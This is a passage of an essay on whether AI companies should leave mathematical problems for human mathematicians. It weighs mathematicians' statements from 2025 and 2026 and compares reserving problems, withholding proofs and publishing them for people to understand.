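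The example shows that being first wasn't what made Fleming's work worthwhile, but it shows less about AI because the alien kept its penicillin to itself. If it had supplied every hospital, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody. A company that publishes its proofs makes them available to everyone, so a mathematician who finds her own proof a year later has lost both priority and the chance to provide a result that others were still waiting for.

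The value of understanding depends less on being first. Lederman thinks that some truths, perhaps including mathematical ones, are good for a person to understand no matter who discovered them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes because he didn't know that Euler had settled that case two centuries earlier. He wrote out the gaps between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the gaps between those (12, 18, 24), and saw that the next gaps were all 6. He experimented further and found that repeated differences of *n*th powers always end in the constant *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1. He made no progress on Fermat's theorem, and everything he found was already known, but when he later studied the topic he understood it much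 better for having found it himself.

On the other hand, the story of a problem that nobody had solved drew him in. A boy who read that a computer had recently solved it might not have started.

Lederman gets little comfort from the value of understanding, since he trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. He compares his feeling to grief for the dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his in-laws live. Chestnut porridge is *skelt* in one village and *pult* in another, and the young people no longer speak the dialect. The loss is real, but the young don't wish that more people had to stay and speak the dialect, and even the old don't want to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain. The comparison is an argument against reserving discoveries for people, though Lederman would dearly like to keep them.

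### What mathematicians have asked for

A workshop at Leiden University in September 2025 led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Its working group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to give credit and responsibility only to humans, to track down the earlier work that an AI drew on, and to publish through peer review instead of by press release. It asks companies that collaborate with mathematicians to meet the same standards. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, by working group member Michael Harris (2026), describes a shared worry that industry publicity misrepresents what mathematics is for. Another member, Jim Portegies, complained to *Scientific American* about secrecy. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof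 system had solved three competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a journal.

The group comes closest to asking for restraint when it advises mathematicians choosing their tools that protecting their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". This advice is about mathematicians' own research and doesn't ask any company to leave a problem alone.

Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, has recently grown more worried about AI after years of public optimism, which included appearing in an OpenAI promotional video. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that promising problems are now what is in short supply in mathematics. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to finish it before the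 original project has matured, so mathematicians may stop telling one another what they are working on. They also can't choose problems that are safe from AI, because no clear boundary separates those from the rest and the companies don't disclose their failures.

Tao has also proposed marking some problems "analysis-required". Taken at face value, this label would still allow people to use AI, but it would make clear to everyone working on the problem, with or without AI, that an answer alone isn't enough.

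Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists issued a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that companies use such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies can now rush to announce a solution without a proper write-up or proper citations. The medallists call for urgent action but make no specific demand, and they do not ask anyone to leave a problem unsolved.

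The only explicit request for AI labs to stop came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had approached some of its nine members about an advisory board, and they formed an independent, unpaid group instead. The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks labs "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The group objects to models that other researchers can't use, so a lab could comply by releasing its model, and anyone could then use it on the same problems. Matteo Capucci (2026), who liked the advice, concluded from it that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access.

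The rest of the advice assumes the labs will carry on. AGMAI wants them to release results as soon as possible, cite earlier work, rewrite the proofs so people can follow them, and admit how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. It also wants them to help fund, but not direct, the work of understanding the results.

OpenAI released more than 700 files on 6 October. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called this "a demonstration of power" and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". The second complaint comes closer to claiming the problems for mathematicians, but the statement urges them to stop working with the company.

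No one in these documents asks a company to leave a problem for people because working on it would be good for them. The stated reasons are mostly the health of mathematics, open science, fair credit and the training of students. So mathematicians have not asked for reserved tasks in the strict sense, even if some may privately want them.

### The case against holding back

In the 2000s Tao helped develop compressed sensing, a way of reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements, which hospitals now use to shorten MRI scans. If a machine could have found that mathematics ten years earlier, and people had held it back so that Tao could have the pleasure of finding it, patients would have had longer scans for those ten years. Most theorems have no such practical use, but people are bad at predicting which ones will, so it is hard to list problems that are safe to delay.

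Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, welcomes machine-made proofs in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that the proof classifying the finite simple groups is too long for almost anyone to absorb. He also gives the example of finding a ship's longitude, once a great and well-rewarded scientific challenge. Satellites now do it, and he says nobody mourns the lost skill. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he thinks mathematicians should become curious about what lies beyond them.

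The comparison with longitude works best for people who only want the answer. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that mathematical answers can't be separated from understanding in this way, because people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know. A captain knows that he wants his position, but an engineer who poses her question badly may get a correct answer that is no use to her. This is a good reason to explain AI's proofs, but it doesn't justify delaying them.

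M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees that understanding matters more than results but thinks the medallists are not critical enough of their own profession. Universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, and Doğan finds it odd to build that system and then blame machines for being good at producing what it rewards.

Gowers declined to sign for a different reason. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He belongs to the second group and didn't want to tell its members that their temperament was wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who also didn't sign, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before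 Anyone Else* (2026). The declaration offers the least to people like him, because if solving problems was only ever a proxy, losing the chance to be first is not the loss of something valuable in itself.

### Keeping AI off a list of problems

Tsimerman would benefit most if AI companies agreed not to work on a published list of problems, though nobody has formally requested this policy. A person who solved one of the problems would really be the first to know the answer. The result would depend on her, if only because the companies had agreed to wait, much as the volunteer firefighters are needed because their town turned down the city's engines.

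A mathematician might enjoy solving a problem reserved for humans less than she hoped, knowing that a machine could have solved it within hours. Gowers's research group in Cambridge tried to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models then learned to do it without that help, and he says that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared, though he still finds the project interesting and valuable. A reserved problem might likewise seem worth solving but no longer urgent. Chess has thrived even though computers play it better than people, but chess fans want to watch a contest, whereas many people who use a theorem only need the result.

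Leaving problems for people to solve would delay the results for those who could use them. If people solved one problem a year from a list of twenty, the average problem would wait ten and a half years. The engineers and patients who might benefit never agreed to that delay, and neither did the mathematicians who would rather use AI on the listed problems.

The agreement would also be fragile. Any lab that broke it would get publicity, so each has a reason to defect, as each of the two clinics did when deciding whether to automate its scans. Suppose ten labs join, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying in any given year. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for one year and about 8% for five. A lab also couldn't undo its defection by switching its machine off, as a clinic could, because the theorem would already be proved.

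Whether the list is paternalistic depends largely on whether mathematicians asked for it. A company that drew it up unasked would be deciding for them what makes their lives go well. If they had asked, the company would be carrying out their wishes, as Mill's law on working hours would have done for factory workers. But it is unclear who could ask on mathematicians' behalf. Martin Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, concedes that AGMAI's nine members are not a representative sample of the profession, which holds a broad range of strong views.

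A much smaller version is easier to defend. Mathematicians often avoid trying to solve a colleague's student's thesis problem before she does. AI companies could do the same, for a year or so, for someone who asks and whose problem has no pressing use. The student would have consented, the delay would be short, and people could keep discussing their ideas openly, which Tao fears they will stop doing. Most of the benefit would go to mathematics as a whole, so the delay would hardly be a favour to her.

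### Solving problems and withholding the proofs

A company might think it kinder to let its AI solve the problems but keep the proofs private. The company's scientists could use the results if they needed them, and everyone else could go on exploring the problems.

On 21 September, OpenAI reported more than a hundred solutions while still working out how to release them. This came close to deliberately leaving problems for humans, though that was not the purpose of the delay. Until the release, someone working on an open problem might have been unable to tell whether OpenAI already had a proof. She risked either abandoning a problem nobody had solved or continuing months after a machine had solved it. AGMAI asked mathematicians what OpenAI should do and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, which a clear plurality of respondents supported, begin with releasing results as soon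 as possible. The respondents were not a random sample, but their replies are the closest thing to evidence of whether mathematicians would consent to withholding, and they suggest that most would not.

If the company hid the solutions completely, it would spare the mathematician the uncertainty by deceiving her. She would announce her theorem believing that nobody had known it before, like the girl whose father secretly lets her win at chess. The company would have judged, without asking her, that she was better off not knowing. It could also choose whom to tell, and when, which would give it a lot of power over mathematics. Everyone else would lose the use of the result, just as they would if AI stayed off the problem, and the mathematician still wouldn't be the first to prove it.

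A student who wants to work on a solved problem can ask her supervisor, or an AI system, not to tell her how the proof goes. This differs from an AI system withholding the proof from everyone, because she chooses what not to know and nobody else has to wait for it.

### Publishing while people work on understanding

She has that option when AI solves problems and publishes the proofs, leaving people to work out what they mean. Anyone who needs a result can use it, nobody is deceived, and those who want to struggle unaided still can. Of the three policies, this comes closest to respect, because it doesn't require a company to decide what is good for mathematicians, or require other people to bear the consequences of that decision. It also leaves people a contribution to make. In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, reported by Plus magazine, Tao said that getting results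 into the body of theory that the next generation learns is the most valuable part of the process and the part least open to AI.

Publishing everything at once is easy to do badly, though. If each of OpenAI's 700 files took three mathematicians three months to digest, the release would use up 525 years of working time. People who had planned their own research could end up tidying a machine's output, on subjects that appealed to a company's publicity department. AGMAI's conditions are meant to prevent this by having the labs do as much of the tidying as their models can manage and fund the rest, while mathematicians decide what is worth understanding. Without those conditions, such a release would do little for mathematicians beyond respecting their right to know.

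Mathematicians would also have to reward one another differently. A young researcher who spends two years finding the idea behind a machine's proof has done what the medallists say matters most, but a hiring committee that counts new theorems will see a gap in her record. Doğan's criticism is most useful here, since universities could change their hiring criteria without any company's help.

The assumption most likely to fail is that AI will remain worse at explaining than at proving. Doğan questions whether the gap will stay so wide, and AGMAI already expects models to write friendly introductions to their own proofs. Nobody can understand a theorem for someone else, so that part of mathematics can't be automated. But if a machine could teach a proof better than any colleague, a mathematician's understanding of it would mainly benefit herself. Her students would no longer need her explanation,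 and a department that kept her lectures for her sake would be reserving a task for humans after all.
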